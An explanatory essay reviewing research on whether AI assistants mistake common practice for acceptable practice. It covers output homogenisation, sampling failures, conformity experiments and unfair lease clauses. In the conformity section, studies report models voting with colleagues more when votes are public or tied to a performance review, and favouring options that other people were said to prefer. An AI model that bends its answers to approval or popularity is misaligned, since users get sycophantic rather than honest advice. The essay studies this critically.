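Preference training removed a lot of variety from Instruct but hardly any from Think, which had little left by then. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or preference training, kept 93% of their variety on average. In this family of models, the choice of demonstrations evidently matters at least as much as raters' preferences.

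The answers narrowed in meaning rather than wording. On a story-writing task, Think's vocabulary became more varied than the base model's, while its stories became more alike. Someone who asks an assistant the same question twice could therefore get the same advice in different words and take the second reply as confirmation. Think also lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, where reasonable answers would be expected to differ.

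Elsewhere, answers vary less partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. On school mathematics problems, Think was right on 93% of attempts and the base model on 56%. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but 38% remained on a programming test. The question of when a landlord may first collect a late fee also has one correct answer, so an assistant should give it every time, even though its answers would then have no variety.

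### Shared answers that are not the most frequent words

If assistants only exaggerated the frequencies in their training data, they should settle on the most frequent options, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 simple requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", asking each model up to eight times. Of the answers, 95% of the trees were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

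But the winning answer was the most frequent word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is more common in writing than "carrot", yet when Parikh asked for a vegetable, "carrot" made up 92% of the 828 answers and "potato" appeared four times. The winning answers had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% they would have had if answers were drawn in proportion to word frequency. More common words did tend to get more answers within a category, but the correlation was weak (0.30).

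These results refute the idea that models just repeat common words. They are less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues' formula, which uses the probability of an answer given the question. For example, people often write about potatoes but may think of a carrot first when asked to name a vegetable. Parikh found signs of this pattern in several base models. Among the few answers that the 105 models gave most often in each category, the base models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

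"Serendipity" needs another explanation. The base version of one Olmo model never produced the word in 199 attempts. After training on demonstrations, it made up 14% of answers. Preference training then reduced that to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. The demonstrations seem to have made the word common and the later stages made it less so, which is the reverse of what we would expect from typicality bias.

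People also converge on the same answers, but less than the models do. In 20 categories with comparable data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The comparison is rough, because the human data come from US undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. In two categories, people converged more than the models. The difference was only one percentage point for occupations, but when naming a country, 66% of the students said the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

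The census suggests that an assistant could misjudge what is "standard" because it has learned which clauses people mention when they describe a typical lease, rather than how many leases contain them. A late-fee clause is a natural example of a lease term, as an oak is of a tree, but most of the Boston leases in Furth-Matzkin's sample had none. This is a conjecture, since Parikh tested one-word answers and not advice, but it would explain confident claims about frequency that no count supports.

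### Models that vary too much, and models that cannot vary on request

Not all models err towards sameness, either. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small assistants with people by dividing each model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices. In the lease example, going from 60/40 to 88/12 would give a ratio of about 1.5.

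On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than people did. Further training on real human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

Developers can therefore correct mode collapse if they have enough examples of what people actually say. The result doesn't show that typicality bias is harmless, because Skobelev and colleagues trained on demonstrations, and they note that the distortions from preference training persist however many preferences developers collect. A corrected model that reproduced the spread of landlords' opinions on late fees would also describe landlords better, but it wouldn't necessarily give tenants better advice.

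Other models appear to have information about variety that their individual answers don't reflect. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

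They scored such results by total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Across five targets, the distance averaged 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the wording of the request, when the model had to produce one answer at a time, and 0.03 when it described the distribution. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the prompt stated the distribution, so describing it took little more than repetition.

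A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues had the model play 100 different respondents, and the combined replies differed from the real survey results by a distance of 0.46. Asking the model once for the overall distribution more than halved the distance, to 0.22, though that estimate was still well off.

Training after the base stage seems to make the problem worse. Across three model families, average distances were 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the assistants. One of these assistants, Mistral 7B, learned from demonstrations without preference training, so raters' typicality bias cannot be the whole cause.

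People who ask an assistant a yes-or-no question may not learn how much practice varies. An assistant that estimated that 60% of leases contain a clause might answer "Yes, that's normal" every time, just as it would if its estimate were 99%. Asking what share of leases contain the clause could reveal the difference, but only as well as the model can estimate that share.

### From typical wording to acceptable conduct

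None of these experiments shows a model concluding that a practice is acceptable because it is common. The probability in Zhang and colleagues' formula is that of a reply, not of the practice the reply describes. If most writing about charging late fees early warned that Massachusetts forbids it, the warning would be the typical reply, and the sharpening that raised "that's standard" from 60% to 88% would make the warning more likely instead.

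Training can make a model's writing more typical with little change in its preference for typical writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of which of two stories was better. Training made the stories more predictable, by 7% to 9% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. But when the trained models acted as judges, their estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. Because the study used only ten story prompts, it can't rule out growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The models were also small, and judging a story is very different from judging a landlord. Still, anyone who infers a model's judgments from how it writes needs separate evidence for that inference.

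For training to produce a prevalence inference, the model would have to learn to link how common a practice is with whether it is acceptable. It could learn this from text that defends a practice by saying everyone does it, or from raters who reward replies that reason this way. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of HelpSteer can't show whether raters reward such reasoning, because it measured how probable the replies' wording was, not what the replies concluded about anyone's conduct.

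A direct test would show a model two versions of a question about whether a lease clause is fair. The clause and the law would be the same in both, but one version would state that 20% of leases contain the clause and the other that 80% do. Comparing the model's verdicts before and after preference training would show whether that stage widened the gap between them.

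## Whether models can tell the typical from the good

Experiments on this question take two forms. Some researchers ask a model separately what is typical and what is good, then compare its answers. Others tell a model what most people chose and see whether its own choice changes. Models mostly distinguish the typical from the good when asked about each separately, but reports of what other people chose often sway them, even when those reports contain no useful information.

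### The average, the ideal and the first number that comes to mind

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about 36 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day and lies told in a week. For each, they asked for the average, the ideal, and the first number that came to mind, which they call a sample. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

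GPT-4's averages and ideals were often far apart. It estimated that 67% of students cheat on an exam and gave 0% as the ideal. For lies told in a week, it gave an average of 8.5 and an ideal of 0. Its averages may not have been accurate (people in an earlier study estimated that 33% of students cheat), but it clearly didn't use the same answer for both questions.

The sample is meant to show which way the model leans when nobody asks for either the average or the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues measure the lean with

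α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive when the sample is on the ideal's side of the average. To compare quantities with different units, they divide α by the distance between the average and the ideal. The result is 0 if the sample is at the average and 1 if it is at the ideal.

The questions came from work by the psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues (2020), who had put them to people. On average, those people thought that a person watches 3.38 hours of television a day and that the ideal is 1.63, and the first number they thought of was 2.87. That gives an α of 0.51 and a normalised value of 0.29, so their sample had moved 29% of the way from the average to the ideal. GPT-4's answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, which give a normalised value of only 0.07. (The text of the paper reports 0.92 for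 this example, which doesn't match its own table.)

GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal's side of the average in 24 of the 36 categories, more than one would expect by chance (p = 0.033). But in 25 categories the samples lay between 2 and 4, including 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day and 2.88 for the dollars a person cheats on taxes. GPT-4 seems to have defaulted to a small number regardless of the topic, and that alone could produce the result. In most categories the average was above 3 and the ideal was below the average, so a program that always answered "3" would have landed on the ideal's side in 26 of the 36.

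The sample question was also ambiguous, since "the number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day" could be a request for a fact or for a recommendation. An assistant's first number is also a poor guide to the range it would describe as usual. Jang and colleagues trace assistants' failure to sample properly to their next-word probabilities, which are already lopsided before the model picks a word.

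### An invented hobby called glubbing

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Sivaprasad and colleagues made up a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one version, they described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it. In another, they described it as unhealthy and gave higher grades to people who did less. They then asked GPT-4 for either the average or the first number of hours that came to mind, with 100 runs of each version.

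When asked for the average, GPT-4 stayed close to the true figure in every version, but its samples did not. They averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was good, 1.7 above the true mean, and 36.5 when less was good, 8.5 below it. Samples and averages did not differ significantly when the prompt had no grades, and random grades produced no significant shift either. So the information about what was good moved the samples, and it moved them much more when less glubbing was good.

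This is the reverse of a prevalence inference, because what was good affected a number that could be mistaken for a report of what was common. Either mistake could mislead a tenant. An assistant that makes this one might say that leases normally charge no late fee for thirty days, because the law requires this, although some landlords in Furth-Matzkin's sample charged one sooner. The tenant would learn the right rule but might wrongly conclude that this landlord was unusual and the next one would be better.

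GPT-4 shows the same lean when it judges what makes a typical example of something. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave it six short descriptions for each of eight categories, including teachers, salads and hospitals. One described a high-school teacher who knew the material but was boring and not very fond of the job. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how "prototypical" each example was. In 39 of 46 cases, the prototypicality rating differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal rating. For cars, the mean ratings were 2.6 for average, 4.1 for ideal and 4.1 for prototypical.

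One of the three questions in the prototypicality score asked whether the description was a "good example", which invites a judgment of quality. But the three ratings agreed closely, so that question alone is unlikely to account for the result. According to research by Bear and Joshua Knobe that inspired the experiment, people's idea of what is normal also mixes the frequent with the good. If assistants treat "normal" and "standard" in the same way, their calling a clause "standard" may partly express approval of it.

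Sivaprasad and colleagues extended this work in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). Their online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that answers drifted towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models. The drift was greater in larger models and in those trained as assistants. In one case study, GPT-4 played a doctor and recommended recovery times for patients. Its recommendations were shorter than the average significantly more often than chance, in line with the shorter time it gave as ideal. A patient whose doctor relied on such a figure could leave hospital too early.

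A model's ideals can also differ from those of the people it advises. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal in 19 categories, while people did so in one. For instance, people's ideal share of high-school students who drink under age was about 14%. Across the everyday quantities, how far GPT-4's samples leaned towards its ideals was essentially uncorrelated with how far people's leaned towards theirs (−0.02), though the stock numbers may partly explain this.

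### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Moral questions offer a clearer test, because what people do and what they ought to do can be opposites. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the study of witnesses to a crime, varied how serious the crime was, from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating somebody until they needed hospital care, and how close the witness was to the culprit, from a stranger to a family member. Each of the six models answered 432 prompts about what is right, 432 about what people do and 432 about what it would do itself.

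On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and predicted that most people would report in about half. When asked what they would do themselves, the models chose to report more than 90% of the time. Their decisions thus matched their judgments of what was right rather than their predictions of what most people would do.

The models' reasons changed too. In one scenario, a witness sees their best friend break into a house and steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right because it protects others and upholds justice. When asked whether people do report, it answered no, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may hold them back.

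The study cannot show whether the models' forecasts were accurate because, as the researchers acknowledge, it has no data on how real people would act in these scenarios. Four people judged 80 of the scenarios as a check, and the models' answers agreed with theirs fairly well. But these people judged whether each crime *should* be reported, so their answers are the wrong standard for a forecast of what witnesses do.

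The pattern also varies between models. The researchers tested four assistant versions of Olmo, the family of open models that Karouzos and colleagues followed through training. Two of them predicted that people would report in only 13% and 11% of cases, but judged reporting right in 77% and 84%. They chose to report in 61% and 53% of cases themselves. Another version predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it judged reporting right (58%). All four had already been through assistant training, so the comparison can't show how that training changed the gap between prediction and judgment.

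The researchers see the models' consistency partly as a fault. Some moral traditions treat duties to family as binding, so a model that predicts loyalty but ignores it in its own decisions may be favouring one culture's values. This worry is fair, because if most people wouldn't report a brother for a small theft, they may recognise an obligation that the model has overlooked. Their reluctance is a reason to examine that obligation, but the number of reluctant people doesn't determine how much weight it deserves.

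The test was also easy in an important respect, because most people agree that serious crimes should be reported, and that view will have appeared many times in a model's training text. Few people have firm views on late fees. Each question also had its own prompt, so the model never had to judge what was right just after reading how many people do otherwise.

### Predicting what people do in games

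If assistants lean towards the ideal, they should be worse than base models at predicting people who do not behave ideally. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

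In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who earned money from every sale described a product, and a buyer decided whether to trust the description. In the negotiation game, the players bargained over the price of a single item. The remaining decisions came from ten-round versions of two classic games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

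For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, such as "accept" or "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with people's choices, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out pairs in which neither model predicted people at all well, or in which one of them gave too little probability to the permitted answers. The table shows the wins and the results of two tests outside the repeated games.

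| What people were deciding | Wins for base models | Wins for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-player games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They also won about five times as often as assistants when both models in a pair received the prompt in the same format, so formatting does not explain the gap. In the bargaining and negotiation games, Shapira and colleagues tried telling the models to predict what a human would do, and base models still won 105 to 3. The assistants therefore predicted people's behaviour less accurately even when the question was clearly not about what people should do.

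Assistants did better than base models when there was no history to consider. They won in single-round games, in lotteries and in the opening round of longer games (by 61 to 32 in bargaining, for example). From the second round of bargaining onwards, base models won 82 to 4. This suggests that training did not simply damage the models' knowledge of people, because assistants should then have lost everywhere.

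Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so training steers a model towards conduct that people endorse. In a long game people also bluff and retaliate, which raters would be less likely to endorse. For the single-round games, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for base models' predictions, 0.41 for assistants' predictions and 0.62 for people's actual choices.

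But people don't always approve of what a textbook recommends. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which few raters would call cooperative or fair. Assistants still won 57 to 14 on games of that type. The results fit the idea that training moves models towards textbook answers at least as well as they fit the idea that it moves them towards approved behaviour. Assistants might also make poorer use of a long history for reasons unrelated to norms, and Shapira and colleagues leave open exactly what gives base models their advantage.

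The results are also limited because the people were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, and because all the pairs were open models, since developers of closed ones don't release the base versions. Still, the results are a reason for caution about advice on ongoing dealings. A tenant who asks how a landlord will react to a complaint, and then to a second one, needs a forecast of how a real person with a grievance will behave, but an assistant may predict the behavior of someone more reasonable.

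### When a model reads what most people chose

So far the models had to supply their own idea of what people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) instead told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, what people preferred. They described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which were worth exactly the same, and said that people preferred one of them, taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, for example. In half the runs, they reversed the preference.

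The model then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and the sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. Both models chose the sure amount more often when it came in the currency people liked. When the sure amount was 10 units, so that taking it didn't reduce the expected winnings, the model took it in the popular currency but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When it was 5 units, which halved the expected winnings, the model did so in 17.0% of runs.

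Following the crowd can make sense when it costs nothing, because a currency that other people like may be easier to spend. It is much harder to defend when it costs 5 units. The lottery pays 5 Tenits plus 5 Tanas on average, so a sure 5 Tenits is worth less, however highly one values Tenits. Dislike of risk could make the sure amount attractive, but Yechiam and Tarabeih checked this by also offering a sure amount in the other currency, and the same model usually turned that down. Still, the crowd did not sway most runs, and adding the cost roughly halved the number it did sway.

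The second study reversed the amounts, so that people now chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. By Bayes' rule, a report of this choice should barely change one's view of which currency people prefer, since anyone who considered the two equal would also take 12 over 11. But the models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In its explanations, GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred that currency.

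Here the model wrongly inferred what people prefer and then adopted that preference, which is a more basic error than following a majority too readily. A model could make a similar mistake about the tenant's lease. If 60 out of 70 tenants signed leases with a late fee that starts early, they accepted the whole lease, perhaps because they liked the apartment. They may not have thought the fee was fair or even noticed it.

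### Forty-three people or ten thousand

Yechiam and Tarabeih next tested whether the number of people behind a report affected the models' answers. They described an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse bets on a coin toss. Each bet paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version, people had mostly refused bets that were slightly in their favour, and in the other, they had mostly accepted even those that offered no advantage. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583.

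The researchers summarised each model's own bets with a loss-aversion figure, which is the weight the model gave to a loss compared with a gain of the same size. A figure of 1 means equal weight, and 2 means that losing $5 counts as much as winning $10.

| Model | People avoided losses, 10,583 participants | People avoided losses, 43 participants | People sought gains, 10,583 participants | People sought gains, 43 participants |
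|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

What people had done affected both models, but the number of people made no significant difference. It was reasonable for the models to respond somewhat to the small experiment, because three-quarters of its participants refused the bet with equal gains and losses, which is unlikely to be chance even among 43 people. But the majority on another bet was only 60%, and the margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 43 participants, compared with about one point with 10,583. A careful reader would therefore give the large experiment more weight.

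It's less clear that the models were wrong to copy at all. How much to fear a loss is partly a matter of temperament, and a language model has no savings to protect. When a prompt describes what people did and then asks for the model's own choice, the model could reasonably take the description as a hint about the answer wanted. This objection is strongest for the last study, in which the models read real research on loss aversion. GPT-4o's figure was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using *only* the information provided, which may explain much of the shift.

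The objection is weaker for the currencies, because the prompt stated that the two were equal in value and did not tell the models to rely on people's choices. The models had the information they needed and still gave weight to popularity.

Presenting the decisions together seems to help. When GPT-4o answered all the coin-toss questions at once, reports of what people had done made a visible difference only for the bet with equal gains and losses, where accepting and refusing were worth the same on average. For the other bets, comparing the amounts side by side apparently helped the model choose better. A tenant might benefit similarly from asking about a clause's frequency, lawfulness and cost in the same message, though nobody tested that here.

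### Conforming for information and for approval

Since the 1950s, psychologists have distinguished between going along with a majority because the others may know something and doing so to be accepted. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two in six models, using a question with no correct answer.

Each model played a member of a 20-person meeting choosing whether to display an apple or a banana. The researchers gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues favoured the other. They then changed a sentence or two of the prompt and counted how often, out of 120 runs, the model voted with its colleagues.

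To test whether the models were seeking approval, the researchers varied whether the ballot was secret or showed each voter's name. Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models) conformed more when their votes were public. Making a vote public adds no information about which fruit would look better, so a model that was only weighing evidence would have voted the same way in both cases. All the models except the smaller Llama conformed more when told that the vote would count in a performance review than when told that it would not.

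The researchers tested the effect of information by adding that the colleagues had seen the room and recorded its lighting and wall colour. The same five models then conformed more. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because people who have seen the room are more likely to choose the fruit that suits it. It also qualifies Yechiam and Tarabeih's result, since models that ignored sample size can respond to the quality of other people's information, at least when the prompt states it plainly.

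Other changes influenced some models without giving them a better reason to agree. Four models gave more weight to a speaker whom colleagues had backed in earlier discussions about meeting times and paint. Three models also followed someone more often if that person wore the same colour of shirt as a popular speaker, although one did so less often and two did not conform in either case.

All of this was role-play, and giving way to colleagues over a fruit display isn't a mistake. An assistant advising a tenant has no colleagues to please, but it does have a user, who may write that all their friends have the same clause and that they would love to sign today. If the assistant agrees, its reply won't show whether it was responding to the friends' experience, which is weak evidence, or to the user's hopes, which are not evidence.

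Early signs suggest that the two kinds of conformity differ inside a model. Bito and colleagues recorded how the internal activity of the larger Llama changed when the ballot became public and when the colleagues became better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. They became similar only near the end, where the model prepares its answer. The analysis covers one model and one task, and the researchers say it is still under way.

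*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looked for where models make moral judgments by examining attention heads, the components that carry information between the words of a text, in 14 models. The heads associated with moral judgments contributed the same share to judgments about prudence, etiquette and taste as to moral ones. That share was only about a fifth larger for judgments of what ought to be than for plain descriptions, and the form of the phrases might explain even that difference. So a model may give different answers about the typical and the good while using many of the same components for both.

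### Telling a habit from a rule

A newcomer who wants to fit in has to work out which of a group's habits are required. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, built this problem into a game for AI agents. A newcomer, run by a small model, tried to answer difficult exam questions and could improve its score by reading the reasoning of two established agents. The established agents shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden rule, and answered "No response." to all others.

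The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The rules were new, so the newcomer couldn't have learned them in training and had to infer them from what it saw. Keeping a record of past discussions was not enough, even when a version of Claude Sonnet played the newcomer. Performance improved when the researchers added a separate step where a model edited the newcomer's message to suit the group, though the results varied widely between rules and between models.

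The researchers then gave the established agents some habits that nobody enforced. In one case the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but the agents also tended to use a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The model described all four as required. In general, the better a model followed the true rule, the more of the meaningless habits it copied. Methods that took into account which messages the group had refused to answer led to less copying, but copying persisted even when the researchers penalised it.

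This comes close to the difference between a descriptive and an injunctive norm. The habits were common, but only the rule carried a sanction, and in Leibo and colleagues' theory sanctions are what make something a norm. Wynn and colleagues point out that children also imitate pointless actions because they take them for rules. Children do this less when the actions have drawbacks or another explanation, but the models' copying did not depend on such cues.

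A newcomer that sees two agents do four things every time has some reason to copy all four, since the others might not help it if it leaves one out. That reason is weaker once unnecessary copying is penalized. But the experiment concerns symbols and nonsense words, and no agent had to decide whether a rule was fair.

### How far the two sets of results conflict

A model can correctly answer separate questions about the typical and the good and still mix them up when a single question involves both. Most of the reassuring evidence comes from separate questions, as in the study of witnesses. When Yechiam and Tarabeih put the popular choice and the decision in the same prompt, popularity had an effect.

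People's requests for advice often look more like Yechiam and Tarabeih's prompts. Tenants may mention that the agent called the clause standard, or that their last lease had it too. Even if they don't, an assistant that begins its reply with "Most leases include a late fee" has introduced a claim about frequency before addressing whether the fee is acceptable.

However, the experiments that reported other people's choices used currencies, bets and fruit. None involved judging whether a practice was fair or lawful, so they don't show that a model would call an unlawful clause acceptable after reading that most leases contain it. An invented currency also gives a model little information beyond what people do, whereas it may have learned a lot about theft or tenancy law. The effect of popularity fell by about half when following it was expensive, which suggests that a good reason not to follow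 the majority weakens it. A model that had learned the thirty-day rule might therefore ignore how common early fees are, while one that hadn't might rely heavily on their frequency, though this is a guess that could be tested.

The lean towards the ideal could also offset a prevalence inference in some conversations. An assistant might say that a practice is common but wrong, as the models did about failing to report a crime. But the lean is not a real safeguard. If an assistant describes landlords as more law-abiding than they are, and then treats whatever they do as acceptable, it has made two mistakes, and the tenant can't tell whether they cancel out.

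### Whether newer models differ

Many of these results come from old models. Yechiam and Tarabeih published in August 2026 but used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and the glubbing experiment used GPT-4. The study of witnesses included somewhat newer systems, such as GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, as well as Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. The newest model in the fruit votes was GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

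In the tests on 500 concepts, the lean towards the ideal was stronger in larger models. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining game, the base models' lead in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. Both trends come from comparing models of different sizes, but newer models also differ in how developers train them and in how long they reason before answering.

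Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 did not conform more when its vote was public. But its conformity rose substantially when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review. A test that only made the vote public would not have found this increase.

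## Standard-form contracts: terms that are common but unfair or void

Contracts are a clearer test of an adviser than currencies, bets or fruit, because the law often settles whether a term is valid, as it does for the five-day late fee. If most leases in a city include a clause that the courts there will not enforce, anyone who concludes that the clause is acceptable because it is common is mistaken, and others can check this against the law.

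Bad terms differ in whether courts will enforce them. Some are unenforceable, meaning a court will not apply them even if both parties signed, for example because a statute forbids them. Lawyers often call such terms void. In the UK and the EU, a court can also refuse to hold a consumer to a term because it is unfair, even if no statute specifically mentions it. Other terms are harsh but valid, and they bind whoever signs them.

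### Why so few people choose their terms

Most of the terms that people ask about come from standard-form contracts, which one party drafts in advance for use with many others. If the customer must accept the whole form or walk away, it is a contract of adhesion. The legal scholar Friedrich Kessler made the idea central to American contract law in a 1943 article, *Contracts of Adhesion*, which criticised the forms that stronger parties impose on weaker ones. *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, a later article, cites Kessler for the worry that the firms behind such contracts have monopoly power. A customer who dislikes a monopolist's terms has nowhere else to go. The same is true if fifty sellers all use the same clause, so the fact that a clause is everywhere can be part of the complaint against it.

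Firms also have less sinister reasons for using forms. Rakoff (1995) explained in *Contracts of Adhesion*, first published in 1983, that forms help stabilise a firm's dealings with the market and suit organisations with many departments and management levels. For instance, a sales clerk who can't change the form can't promise something that head office would refuse to honour. But forms are equally useful to the firm in these ways whether their terms are fair or unfair.

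Customers do little to correct these terms because few read them. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) cites research in which only one or two of every thousand retail software buyers looked at the licence before buying. Macneil (1984) thought that nobody could honestly say consumers ought to read such documents. Leases get more attention. In a 1970 survey, 57% of tenants said they had read theirs thoroughly before renting, but a tenant who reads every word may still not know which clauses a court would enforce.

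Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) is the most sweeping attack on these forms. It argues that they take away rights that legislatures and courts give people by default, such as suing in a convenient court or claiming compensation for a faulty product. Customers don't know this is happening, a condition Radin calls "sheer ignorance", so they haven't really agreed to it. Because a firm does this to all its customers, its own rules replace the ones that elected lawmakers chose, which Radin calls "democratic degradation". She proposes that courts throw out such forms entirely and apply the default rules instead, and that customers be able to sue over the loss of basic rights as a wrong in itself.

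Radin argues that if clauses excusing firms from liability are widespread, courts should treat this as initial evidence that consumers did *not* choose them. This makes sense if customers differ in what they want. Some would presumably pay extra to keep the right to sue, so if customers were really choosing, some sellers would probably offer it. But a clause could also be universal because nearly everyone prefers the lower price.

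### What a harsh term might buy

*Regulation Through Boilerplate* (2014), Ben-Shahar's review of Radin's book, is based on that second possibility. Ben-Shahar, a law professor, happily accepts Radin's label of "boilerplate apologist". He first denies that people would be better informed without the fine print. In Radin's example of a simple agreement, Sally buys John's bicycle for $120. If a wheel falls off, the law on implied warranties decides who pays, and the explanation of warranties in one treatise runs to 325 pages. Sally is no more likely to know those rules than to read a form.

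Ben-Shahar's main argument is about price. A firm that offers a weaker warranty or faces fewer lawsuits has lower costs, and he finds it hard to believe that none of the saving reaches customers. Many travellers choose a cheap non-refundable ticket over a more expensive refundable one. Making every ticket refundable would take away that choice and could shift costs between passengers. Suppose, in an invented example, that refunds cost an airline $60 for each business traveller and $10 for each holidaymaker, and that it carries equal numbers of both. If it had to offer refunds to everyone at a single fare, it would need to add $35 to each ticket. Holidaymakers would pay $25 more than their own refunds cost, subsidising business travellers, who are probably richer.

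Ben-Shahar is persuasive about tickets, where the restriction is easy to see and the discount is easy to compare, but it is less clear that his argument extends to clauses nobody notices. Hoffman and Strezhnev wrote in *Leases as Forms* (2021) that they knew of no study that had found a price effect for an ordinary contract term, apart from a few conspicuous ones such as warranties and interest rates. Such effects could be small and hard to measure, but without evidence of them, the discount for unnoticed clauses is an assumption.

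The argument is weaker still for void clauses. A clause that a court won't enforce can save a landlord money only when tenants believe it and drop claims they could have won. If the landlord passed on the saving as lower rent, the tenants who didn't know their rights would be subsidising those who did. Ben-Shahar expects educated and wealthy consumers to be better at using their legal rights, so poorer and less educated tenants would tend to subsidise richer and better educated ones.

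Boardman, in *Consent and Sensibility*, a review of the same book, objects to Radin on different grounds. Radin argues in terms of consent, but her remedy is about welfare. If some rights are too important for people to sign away, then even a customer who read and understood every line should not be able to sign them away, and better consent would not solve the problem. This seems right, and it matters for advisers because explaining a clause clearly helps a tenant decide whether to accept a harsh but valid term but doesn't make a void term binding.

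### How common void clauses are

The late-fee figures come from Furth-Matzkin's sample of 70 Boston leases. According to Florencia Marotta-Wurgler's review of the study for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, 51 of the leases (73%) had at least one unenforceable clause and 65 (93%) had at least one misleading clause. All 70 leases left out at least 19 of 26 possible provisions on tenants' rights and landlords' duties. About a third of the landlords tried to disclaim the warranty of habitability, which is the landlord's duty to keep a home fit to live in. Massachusetts does not let tenants waive this warranty.

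A figure of 73% does not mean that any particular void clause is common. Only 16 of the 70 leases (23%) had a void clause excusing the landlord from liability, for example. A long contract has many chances to contain something invalid. In *AGB-DE* (2024), experts marked 179 of the 3,764 clauses in 93 German consumer contracts as potentially void, or 4.8%. The average contract had 40 clauses. If each had a 4.8% chance of being void, independently of the rest, the chance of finding at least one in a contract would be

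1 − (1 − 0.048)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.86

The real share is probably lower, since void clauses are likely to cluster in badly drafted contracts. Still, most such contracts could contain at least one void clause even if nearly all their clauses are valid. An assistant that gave only one of these facts could make a customer far too relaxed or far too alarmed.

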